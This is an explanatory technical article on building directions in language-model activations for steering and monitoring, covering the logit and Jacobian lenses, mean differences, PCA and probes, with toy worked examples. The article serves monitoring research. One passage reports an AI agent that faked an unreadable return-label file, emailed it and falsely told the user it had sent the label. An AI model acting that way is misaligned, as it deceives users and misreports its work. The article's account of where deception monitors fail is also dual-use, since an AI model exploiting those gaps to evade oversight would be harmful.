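# Token-anchored and data-derived directions for steering and monitoring language models

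## What a direction is, and how it is read and written

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. As it runs, it produces intermediate results called activations, which are long lists of numbers. Many concepts, including well-studied ones such as sentiment, refusal and truthfulness, correspond to directions in the space of these lists. A direction is a list of numbers of the same length. Researchers can use it to monitor the model, by measuring how strongly a concept is present in the activations, or to steer the model, by shifting the activations along it to change the output. Neither use requires retraining the model.

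Every word or word fragment that a model can output has its own row of numbers in the model's final weight matrix, and researchers can use that row as a direction without changing it. They can also record the model's activations on example text and compute a direction from them. A safety team that wants an internal signal for deception, for example, has to choose between these two sources.

### From tokens to token scores

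A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Gemma 2-2B, the small Google model that is the main subject of Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues' *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), uses vectors of 2,304 numbers and has 26 layers.

The residual stream is the vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer reads it and adds something to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, writes the residual stream at a given layer as the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This sum makes vectors convenient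 to work with, because whatever an early layer adds stays in it unless a later layer cancels it, and people can add a vector of their own in the same way.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

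A toy model with three numbers and two tokens shows the arithmetic. Let the residual stream be h = (2, 1, 2), let the row for "No" be (0.6, 0.8, 1) and let the row for "Yes" be (0, 0, 1). To get a token's score, multiply the row and the residual stream number by number and add up the products. "No" gets 1.2 + 0.8 + 2 = 4 and "Yes" gets 2, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 88% and 12%. (Real models also rescale the vector before this step. The toy leaves that out.)

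### Reading

The same multiply-and-add operation, the dot product, is how one reads a direction. For a direction w and an activation h,

reading = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

Subtracting the "Yes" row from the "No" row gives the direction w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which happens to have length 1. Its reading on h is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2, the gap between the two token scores. The third number is the same in both rows, so it cancels. Galeone and colleagues subtract one set of rows from another because a single row mostly points along whatever all tokens have in common.

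A reading becomes a detector once someone sets a threshold and flags everything above it. For instance, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reads the activation at the last token of a text and uses w · h to score whether an answer is true or a review is positive.

All of this assumes that a concept lies along a straight line, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis has a strong form, which covers every concept, and a weak form, which covers only some. Barez and colleagues count the success of simple classifiers and of steering as support for the weak form, but they also list counterexamples, including concepts that follow a curve through the space or spread over several interacting parts of it. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. A direction may therefore fail because the concept it is meant to capture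 does not lie along a straight line.

### Writing: steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αw

With α = 3, the toy activation becomes (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4, 2) = (3.8, 3.4, 2). The reading rises from 2 to 5, and the probability of "No" rises from 88% to over 99%. In a real model, the direction is usually added in a middle layer, and later layers transform the result before it reaches the token scores, so the effect is much harder to predict.

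α means little by itself, because the scale of activations differs so much between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured the average variance per dimension among texts with the same label and found about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. They therefore set the step as a fraction of the activation's length. Researchers also have to choose which token positions to edit. Sadeghi and Becker start at the last token of the prompt, while *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards an organisation's values, makes the edit at every step of generation.

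Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. For a direction of length 1,

h′ = h − (h · w)w

Since the toy reading is 2, ablation subtracts 2w = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2). The new reading is zero, and "No" and "Yes" now tie at 50% each. Unlike steering, which adds the same vector whatever the model is processing, ablation subtracts the reading times w, so an activation with a reading of zero doesn't change.

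A direction is sufficient for a behaviour, at least in the setting tested, if adding it produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it stops the behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports both tests on a Llama model, using a direction that separated two kinds of response. Adding the direction raised the rate of the behaviour from 0% to 86%. Ablating it cut the natural rate by more than half, which is good evidence that the direction matters, though a good part of the behaviour remained. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

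### Two families of direction

A token-anchored direction is computed from one or more vocabulary tokens using the unembedding matrix, while a data-derived direction is computed from activations recorded on text. Galeone and colleagues make nearly the same distinction and call the two kinds "hand-picked" and "data-driven".

The line is less clean than the names suggest. The Jacobian lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, gives one vector per token at each layer, and so belongs with the token-anchored directions. But it corrects for the layers between the activation and the output, and estimating that correction took a thousand prompts of ordinary text. On the other side, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features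 at a time, needs a great deal of data and no labels at all. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, compares methods by what each one needs, and the same comparison shows how the families overlap:

| Direction | Starts from chosen tokens | Needs sample text | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding row, or one set of rows minus another | Yes | No | No |
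| Jacobian lens vector | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean difference (average activation with the concept minus average without it) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Probe (a classifier trained on activations) | No | Yes | Yes |
| SAE feature | No | Yes | No, but someone must name it afterwards |

Choosing tokens also requires judgement. For their study of made-up answers, Galeone and colleagues built one direction from cautious opening words minus confident ones, and another from refusing words minus compliant ones. They chose the confident words partly by looking at how the model begins its fabrications, so the first direction depends partly on data. They also counted the token "It" as cautious in the first contrast and compliant in the second. Both placements are defensible, but another researcher could easily have chosen otherwise.

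The paper's mean differences seem to depend on human judgement too, although the paper describes them as free of it. Someone wrote the fifty questions about invented entities and the fifty about real ones, and any accidental difference between the two sets becomes part of the direction.

### The choice in practice

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) that were asked to return a cabinet and forward the return-label email to a friend. The label attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task. A user who sees only the final report cannot detect this deception, so a warning from the model's internal state would be useful.

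The team could get the vector for that warning in two ways. The first is to take tokens such as "lie" or "trick" and read their directions. This needs no examples of deception, but it will miss anything the model represents in a form that it is not about to put into words, a weakness that *J-Space* notes for the Jacobian lens. The second is to collect honest and deceptive transcripts and compute a direction from the contrast. This needs enough real cases of deception, which are scarce. Zhang and colleagues had so few examples of concealment and evasive wording that they had a model write additional dialogues from twelve scenario templates. A direction computed from such material may track the style of the templates rather than deception.

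The team also has to know whether it wants to read a concept (detect it) or write it (steer the model with it). In all three models that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the direction that best detected truthfulness was not the one that best steered it, and the same was true for sentiment. No single number can therefore rank directions, so researchers use several measures.

### Yardsticks for writing

Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes the intended concept and nothing else. A change in behaviour does not establish specificity, because the same change can come from a vector that disrupts the model broadly, or from an accident of how the vector was built (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026, *SteerCheck*). Barez and colleagues propose measuring specificity as the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and a set of control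 behaviours. If steering shifts refusal by 30 points and two control behaviours by 5 points each, specificity is 30/40, or 0.75. The figure depends heavily on the controls, so choosing behaviours that were never likely to change will inflate it.

Perfect specificity is hard to reach because steering along one direction also changes the reading along any direction that is not perpendicular to it. Suppose a second concept in the toy model lies along u = (0, 1, 0). Steering by 3w unintentionally raises the reading along u from 1 to 3.4. Models probably represent many more concepts than their vectors have numbers, in which case the directions cannot all be perpendicular.

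Side effects are all the unintended changes, from lost ability to altered predictions on unrelated text. The usual measure for the latter is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence on neutral text. Take a sentence that has nothing to do with the concept, and compare the model's next-token probabilities without the intervention (p) and with it (q):

KL = Σ p(token) × ln( p(token) / q(token) )

The researcher sums over the whole vocabulary, then averages over many neutral sentences. A value of zero means the predictions stayed the same. If the toy prompt had been neutral text, steering by 3w would have given a value of about 0.24. Luo and colleagues keep the value between 0.09 and 0.11 for every vector they compare, measured on their own set of neutral prompts.

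They match the divergence rather than the vectors' lengths because vectors of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts. In the toy model, a step of length 3 along (0, 0, 1) raises both token scores by 3, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and the divergence at zero. A step of the same length along w produces a divergence of 0.24. This weakens controls like Jalal-Kamali's random vector, which had the right length but may have disturbed the model far less. Matching the KL divergence also has a limitation, which Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge, because two interventions can do equal harm on neutral text and unequal harm on the task at hand.

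### Yardsticks for reading

The most common metric for detectors is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two deceptive transcripts score 5 and 2 and two honest ones score 3 and 1, the deceptive transcript scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

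A team that runs a monitor also needs a threshold, which determines the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds that matter. For example, a deception probe with an AUROC of 0.98 could catch only 60% of deceptive cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, and only 20% at a rate of 1%. If the team ran this probe on 10,000 agent transcripts, of which 100 were deceptive, reviewers would receive 60 true alarms and 198 false ones at the 2% rate, or 20 true alarms and 99 false ones at the 1% rate.

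### Generalization

A direction used to monitor or steer a model has to work on inputs unlike those that produced it, such as new topics, other phrasings and longer conversations, and sometimes on another model. Test scores are often weak evidence that it will. Sadeghi and Becker computed and tested their truthfulness directions on questions from the same benchmark, and they note that they cannot distinguish a real gain from a good match to the test data. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often perform worse even on related tasks.

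Deception is hard to probe for, first because the word covers outright false claims, omissions and evasions, among other things. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) points to probes that flag honest answers even in simple scenarios. It recommends that an organisation first define which kind of deception it is worried about, then choose a probe to match.

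## Directions built from output tokens

### From one row to a contrast

The simplest token-anchored direction is a single row of the unembedding matrix. Adding a token's row to the last residual stream raises the score of that token and of every other token whose row points partly the same way. In the toy model, adding the "No" row, (0.6, 0.8, 1), raises the score of "No" by 2 and the score of "Yes" by 1. Half of the increase for "No" comes from the third number, which is the same in both rows and so has no effect on the probabilities. The row is a poor detector for the same reason. Its reading is 4 on both the original h and the activation (0, 0, 4), even though (0, 0, 4) makes "No" and "Yes" equally likely.

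A contrast removes the shared part. The researcher picks a set A of tokens typical of one response and a set B typical of the opposite response, averages the rows in each set, and subtracts:

d = normalize( mean of the rows in A − mean of the rows in B )

Normalizing scales the result to length 1. Each set can hold a single token, as in an experiment by Galeone and colleagues on output format. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2-2B for JSON, a data format that opens with "{", but the model always wrapped its answer in a code fence, a line of three backticks that marks a block of code. They subtracted the row for the fence from the row for "{" and added the result at layers 20 to 25, near the end of the model.

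On 32 simple arithmetic questions, the model used the fence every time with α below 2.5 and never with α above 3.5. Without the fence, every answer was still correct and in valid JSON, and the added vector was only 0.6% as long as the activation. None of 100 random directions of the same length affected the fence, and neither did any of ten contrasts between irrelevant tokens. The token contrasts are the stronger control because they came from the same matrix as the steering vector.

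This is about the easiest case for a token contrast, because the behaviour is a choice between two tokens and the edit was to layers where the model was already making that choice. A concept such as deception doesn't correspond to a single token, and a team may want to detect it well before the model starts to write.

### Why the steering vector differs from the reading vector

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gave token contrasts a mathematical basis. Park and colleagues treat a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same, and they describe it with word pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" for the concept "male to female". If the difference between the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix points the same way for every pair, that shared direction represents the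 concept. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, this held approximately for 26 of the 27 concepts they tested. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* proves that a direction built from differences between rows of the unembedding matrix works as a detector at the last layer. If the next word must be either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are proportional to the dot product of the last-layer activation and the male-to-female direction. The paper also describes an advantage over probes. If most French text were about men, a probe trained to recognize French could also learn to respond to maleness, while a difference between the rows for French and English words would not pick up that correlation.

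Steering needs a different vector from the one used for reading. In the toy model, adding 3w also changed the reading along a second concept, u = (0, 1, 0). Adding (5, 0, 0) instead raises the reading along w by the same amount and leaves the reading along u unchanged. This vector is perpendicular to u but not parallel to w. Park and colleagues prove that, in general, a steering vector must have a positive reading along its own concept's direction and a zero reading along the direction of every concept that can vary independently of it.

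Nobody can list all those other concepts, so Park and colleagues estimate the correction from the vocabulary. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept gives little information about an unrelated one. Learning that a word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They then compute Cov(γ), the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, which records how the numbers in a row vary together across the vocabulary. Its inverse gives what they call the causal inner product, a replacement for the ordinary dot product under which independent concepts come out perpendicular:

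⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

The steering vector for a concept with direction d is then Cov(γ)⁻¹d. In one test, the model's top choice to complete "Long live the" was "king". Adding the male-to-female steering vector at a strength of 0.1 made "Queen" the top choice, and at 0.4 "king" was no longer in the top five. Across a set of similar prompts, the vector raised "queen" relative to "king" without changing "King" relative to "king", so it did not affect capitalization.

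The theory allows a family of inner products, and Park and colleagues used the simplest one without a principled reason for preferring it. Their results also cover only the last layer, which is a greater limitation for steering and monitoring because most interventions take place in the middle of the model.

### Why the logit lens fails in early layers

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to interpret it in terms of output tokens. This works reasonably well in late layers, because the few remaining layers change little of the residual stream. In earlier layers, the same information may be represented in different coordinates from those the output uses.

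Suppose the remaining layers of the toy model move the third number into first place, the first into second and the second into third. A middle-layer activation of (0, 0, 5) then becomes (5, 0, 0) at the end, and its reading along w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 3. The logit lens applies w directly to the middle-layer activation and gets 0. The right vector at that layer is (0.8, 0, 0.6), which gives 3.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues show the same failure in a real model. One prompt required Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars from a description and then give its colour. In the upper layers, the logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red". In layers before about 58% of the model's depth, it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Their own method, the Jacobian lens, showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

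### Building the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens replaces the missing layers with an estimate of their average effect. The estimate starts with a single prompt, a layer ℓ and a token position t. A very small change to one number in the residual stream there may slightly change every number in the final residual stream. The Jacobian is a table of how fast each final number changes with each number at layer ℓ, with one row for each final number and one column for each number at layer ℓ. For Gemma 2-2B, it would have 2,304 rows and 2,304 columns. In the toy example, it is the table that moves the three numbers to their new places.

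A change at position t can affect the output at that position and, through attention, at every later one. There is therefore a separate Jacobian for each later position t′, and each prompt gives different values. Gurnee and colleagues average over all of them:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Each of the thousand prompts was 128 tokens long and came from text resembling the model's training data. A Jacobian from one prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and the concept's role in that prompt. When the Jacobians are averaged, effects that depend on the context tend to cancel out, leaving the general tendency.

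The last step is to multiply J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix, W_U. The product W_U J_ℓ has one row per vocabulary token, and each row is that token's J-lens vector at layer ℓ. Equivalently, a token with unembedding row w has the J-lens vector J_ℓᵀw, which is how w became (0.8, 0, 0.6) in the toy example. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The quality of the readouts was fairly consistent when Gurnee and colleagues held attention patterns fixed, took medians instead of means, or counted only the present token or only later ones. For Sonnet 4.5, they stopped the calculation at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

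Averaging over all later tokens may capture distant plans poorly, because influence between positions is very uneven. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each position influences itself and each later one, and found that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the total. The strong pairs are mostly a position with itself or a near neighbour, plus those involving a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. A lens built from only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions found intermediate concepts better.

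Yan and colleagues also explain why an average of tiny local effects can describe a whole activation. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction), the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the final residual stream from the middle one:

average Jacobian = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

Here h is the middle activation and y is the average final activation that follows from it. Real activations aren't Gaussian and layers aren't linear, and in Qwen3-8B the errors from both causes grew with the distance to the output. This may explain why the Jacobian lens, like the logit lens, produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues leave open another possibility, that those layers hold little that the model could put into words.

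### Comparison with the tuned lens

The tuned lens, an older method, also places a linear map between a middle layer and the unembedding matrix. Researchers train the map so that the resulting token probabilities match the model's final ones. The map can therefore learn to use anything in the activation that correlates with the output, even if the model doesn't use it to produce that output.

As a result, the tuned lens tends to skip the intermediate steps. On the Mars prompt, it showed "red" from 38% depth onwards, with "Mars" appearing below it in some layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from a constant added by training. This constant is the same for every input, so the improvement in those layers did not depend on the activation.

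The comparison of the three lenses used six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On all six, the Jacobian lens ranked the hidden concept higher than the other two lenses did. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and word associations, and substantial for translation, order of operations, rhyme and spelling errors. The tuned lens came last overall. All the hidden concepts were single tokens, so the test did not cover concepts that span several tokens.

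The ranking reverses if the goal is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is then the best of the three and the Jacobian lens the worst through most of the network. This helps explain a failed replication on the small model GPT-2. The post *J-Lens* reports that the Jacobian lens did worse there at recovering the model's top next token at all 11 layers tested. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis, found a similar weakness in the larger GPT-2 medium and traced it to the average Jacobian giving too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J_ℓ, which blends in some of the logit lens, corrected this. At layer 12 the blend scored 0.294, against 0.275 for the logit lens alone. These results are a reason to check a lens before using it on a small model, but they don't test whether it can find intermediate concepts.

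Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens correlational and their own lens causal. This distinction matters in practice because a model's output also depends on activations at positions other than the one under study, and these often carry related information. A regression would include part of their effect in its estimate for the activation under study, while a Jacobian holds the other positions fixed. Under the conditions of the theorem that Yan and colleagues use, a regression onto the same future activations would give exactly the same map as the average Jacobian, but the theorem assumes that the output depends on a single activation.

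### Reading with the lens

The most common readout is a ranked list of tokens. The researcher applies J_ℓ to the activation, rescales the result as the model would, multiplies by the unembedding matrix, and sorts the scores:

lens(h) = softmax( W_U norm(J_ℓ h) )

A team that cares about only one concept can take the J-lens vector v for a single token and use the dot product v · h as a detector, instead of reading the whole list. Gurnee and colleagues do this when they need to decide whether a specific concept is present.

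A third readout, sparse decomposition, approximates the activation as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, each with a positive weight. A ranked list can fill up with near-synonyms such as "big", "bigger" and "large", because their vectors are similar and all score highly. In a decomposition, once "big" is in the sum, "large" adds little and usually drops out. The method needs a limit on the number of vectors because a vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so an unlimited sum could reproduce any activation in many different ways.

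This limit defines the J-space, the set of all points that a positive combination of at most k J-lens vectors can reach. Gurnee and colleagues usually set k no higher than 25, roughly the number of vectors they found to be meaningfully active at once. The J-space part of an activation is the point in the J-space nearest to it. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in residual stream activations.

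Researchers can apply the same tools to a direction instead of an activation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) approximates a direction as a sparse combination of J-lens vectors and also lists the tokens whose vectors align with it most and least. A data-derived direction comes without a label, so these methods are a quick way to find out which words it promotes.

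### Swapping two concepts

J-lens vectors also serve for steering and ablation, with the same formulas as any other direction. Gurnee and colleagues add a more precise edit, which exchanges one concept for another and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For a source vector v_s and a target vector v_t, they form the two-column matrix V = [v_s v_t] and compute

c = V⁺h
h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

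V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the coefficients c of v_s and v_t in the projection of h onto their plane. The function σ swaps the two coefficients, and the second line writes them back into h.

These amounts differ from ordinary readings. Suppose v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3.3, 0.4, 2). The activation h contains 3 units of v_s and 0.5 units of v_t, plus a component of 2 outside their plane. The ordinary reading along v_t is 2.3 instead of 0.5 because v_t overlaps with v_s. Swapping the amounts gives 0.5v_s + 3v_t, so the new activation is (2.3, 2.4, 2), with the third component unchanged. In a real example, Sonnet 4.5 was working out how many legs an animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6.

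The edit is geometrically precise, but it also changes anything else the model represents in the plane of the two vectors. If the "spider" and "ant" vectors are poor matches for the model's representations of the animals, the swap will replace only part of the concept.

### What a lens costs to fit

Backpropagation, which traces an effect backwards through the network, takes most of the computation in fitting a Jacobian lens. Each prompt needs one backward pass for each dimension of the residual stream, although a single pass covers all the layers and a GPU can run many passes at once.

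| Model | Prompts | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) | 100 | One L4 processor | 40 minutes |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,000 | One L4 processor | About 6.7 hours |
| Inkling (66 layers) | 250 | Two machines with eight H200 processors each | 18.6 hours |

The GPT-2 figures come from *Anthropic's J-Lens*. The figures for Inkling, a Thinking Machines model, total roughly 300 processor-hours and come from the page that distributes its lens, *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*.

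Far fewer prompts may be enough. Gurnee and colleagues found that on Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on as few as 10 prompts beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more prompts brought modest gains. At the speed reported for Inkling, 10 prompts would take about an hour and a half on one machine. Early layers need more data. In GPT-2 medium, the estimation error at layer 4 was about four times that at layer 20. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, matching layer 20's accuracy at layer 4 would take about 16 times as many prompts.

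A team fits the lens only once per model, and reading with it then takes little compute. However, *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, notes that a lens is specific to one checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights). A team that retrains its model will therefore probably need to fit the lens again.

### Concepts longer than one token

J-lens vectors exist only for single tokens, and many concepts have no single-token name. In a test where a model considered blackmailing someone, the closest token in the J-lens output was the fragment "black". "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two separate entries that the reader has to connect. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", the reader must work out which belongs to which.

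Adding or averaging the vectors for the separate tokens doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores their order. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that "black hole" and "hole black" have the same sum. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, give an example where both orders make real words: in the Gemma 2 vocabulary, "ad" followed by "mit" makes the English word "admit", and the reverse makes "mitad", Spanish for "half".

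Valois and colleagues preserve the order of a word's tokens by representing the word as a sequence of unembedding rows, called a frame. To compare two words, they match the rows position by position, using the inner product of Park and colleagues. To represent a concept, they average the frames of related words. Single-token words make up less than 1% of the entries in the multilingual dictionary they used, so frames cover far more words than single-token methods do. Because a frame is a list of vectors rather than one direction, they can't simply add it to the residual stream. Instead, they use it to choose among the model's most likely next tokens.

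Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens from recorded activations. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word without containing it. They averaged the model's activations at the end of each word's passages, subtracted the overall average, and corrected for the covariance of the activations. On prompts whose hidden concept was one to four tokens long, the template lens performed about equally well at every length, while the Jacobian lens got sharply worse as the concept grew longer. The template lens can show "blackmail" as a whole word, but it requires a few hundred runs of the model per word and a list of words fixed in advance. It also sometimes jumps to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. Its vectors are data-derived, since they come from labelled passages.

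The oracle lens replaces the fixed list with two trained models, one that proposes phrases and one that turns them into vectors. In the blackmail test it produced "blackmail him by revealing", which a human reviewer could act on without guessing. It takes much more compute than the other lenses, and its phrases explained 31% of the variance in activations after a correction for covariance.

Gong and colleagues propose a method that needs less compute, the Concept Lens. It uses tokens from the Jacobian lens's ranked list as possible first words and has the model complete each one into a phrase, with the original prompt as context. The method then gives the model each phrase followed by a neutral sentence about Paris being the capital of France. It records the activations on that sentence and subtracts their usual values, which leaves a vector for the phrase. Finally, it ranks the phrases by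 how well their vectors match the activation under study.

These vectors were tested on 500 ordinary words to check that they keep the meaning of the whole word. Each word was split in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and the resulting vector was compared with the J-lens vectors for the unsplit words. It was closest to the correct word's vector in at least 98% of cases on all five open models tested, compared with at most 67% when the vectors for the two fragments were simply averaged.

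Finding an unknown concept is harder. Across 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts, the method placed the hidden phrase among its top ten results 37% of the time on average, compared with 22% for the template lens. Starting from a related single-token lens, the R-lens, raised this to 55%. When Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the list of candidates, the ranking step put it in the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens, so the main difficulty is proposing the right phrase. A safety team that already knows which phrase to look for, such as "prompt injection", can skip that step.

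## Directions learned from examples

If a team can't name a concept with a single token, it can collect examples of the concept and compute a data-derived direction from them. Each method of computing the direction optimizes something different, so the same examples can produce very different vectors.

### The mean difference

The researcher writes N pairs of texts, where one text in each pair shows the concept and the other doesn't. Running both through the model and recording the activation at the same layer and token position gives h₊ and h₋. The direction is the average difference:

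v = (1/N) Σ (h₊ − h₋)

This equals the average positive activation minus the average negative one, so the examples don't have to come in pairs. Pairing makes it easier to keep everything else the same.

*Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) describes a toolkit that generates pairs of contrasting prompts from a template. One prompt tells the model to act as if it is extremely "filled with love", and the other replaces "love" with "hate". A dataset usually has 100 to 500 sentences, and the toolkit typically reads the activation at the last token. For concepts with no natural opposite, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, record the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about {concept}" and subtract the average activation for 100 other concepts.

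Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove what the mean difference optimizes. Of all possible vectors, it gives the smallest average squared distance between each positive activation and its shifted negative partner:

average of ‖h₊ − (h₋ + v)‖²

The proof covers distances between activations, not how later layers respond to the shift. The objective also does not account for the effect on activations that are already positive. Im and Li steered a Llama chat model towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. On questions where the model already preferred the corrigible answer, steering lowered the average probability of that answer by 44 percentage points.

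The most common problem is a confound that all the positive examples share. Suppose a concept raises the first number of an activation by 2, and every positive text is also longer than its negative counterpart, which raises the second number by 1. Every pair then differs by (2, 1), so the average does too, and adding more pairs does not remove the effect of length. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) says that positive and negative examples often differ in length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing.

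Example pairs can easily differ in more than the intended concept. One pair for formality in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts drafting a professional email about quarterly performance with texting a friend about the quarter. A vector from pairs like this could represent the medium or the audience as well as formality. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses a stricter method, with 200 sentence pairs per personality trait, matched for length, topic and syntax. But matching removes only the confounds that researchers anticipate, and it can't separate concepts that the model represents together. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) cites a "happiness" vector that made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests.

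The language of the prompts also changes the vector. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reports a vector for each of 31 languages, computed as the mean difference between a model's activations in its default assistant behaviour and in role-playing. Cosine similarity to the English vector (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Similarity was 0.969 between two independent English runs and 0.886 between two Swahili runs, so sampling noise explains little of the difference between the English and Swahili vectors.

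### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Researchers in representation engineering (RepE), a family of methods for reading and steering models, apply PCA to the paired differences and use the first component as the direction.

Im and Li argue that using the first principal component of the differences between paired examples can miss the shift the researcher wants. Suppose three pairs have the differences (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1). Their mean, (2, 0), is the shift that all three share. Standard PCA first subtracts this mean, which leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1). The first component is therefore (0, 1), perpendicular to the shared shift. If all three differences were identical, subtracting the mean would leave only zeros, and the first component would be undefined.

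The result depends on whether the researcher's implementation of PCA subtracts the mean. Siddique and colleagues give a formula that doesn't. It picks the unit vector with the largest sum of squared readings over the differences. In this example, (1, 0) scores 12 and (0, 1) scores 2, so the formula finds the shift. If the differences were (2, 5), (2, 0) and (2, −5), however, (1, 0) would still score 12 but (0, 1) would score 50, so the formula would pick (0, 1) instead. Skipping the subtraction helps only when the shared shift is large compared with the variation around it.

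The same problem appears in real activations. When Im and Li plotted their corrigibility examples, the positive and negative ones separated along the mean difference but not along the principal components. The components also steered less well than the mean difference on most of the behaviours Im and Li tested. A component has no sign, since w and −w capture the same variance, so the researcher still needs labels to decide which direction points toward the positive examples.

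PCA is even more likely to find a direction unrelated to the target concept when it is run on the activations themselves instead of on paired differences. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) studied how Llama-2-7B represents people's birth years. The variance along the top component was about 6,700 times the variance along the paper's best probe direction for birth year, and that direction had little overlap with the top component.

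### Probes

The most common probe is logistic regression, which turns a reading into a probability:

P(concept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels, and w then serves as the direction. The Fisher discriminant, an older classifier, has a direct formula:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two classes, and Σ is the covariance matrix within a class. The formula starts from the mean difference and gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. This is sensible for detection, but it can produce a poor steering vector. Suppose the class averages differ by 2 in the first coordinate, whose variance is 4, and by 0.1 in the second, whose variance is 0.01. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated, w is (2/4, 0.1/0.01) = (0.5, 10). The classes differ by one standard deviation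 in each coordinate, so both coordinates are equally useful for detection. But a steering step along w would mostly change the second coordinate and push it far outside its normal range.

Emneby and colleagues show that ordinary regression has the same tendency. They consider a probe that predicts a continuous quantity, such as a birth year, and derive its weight on each principal component:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

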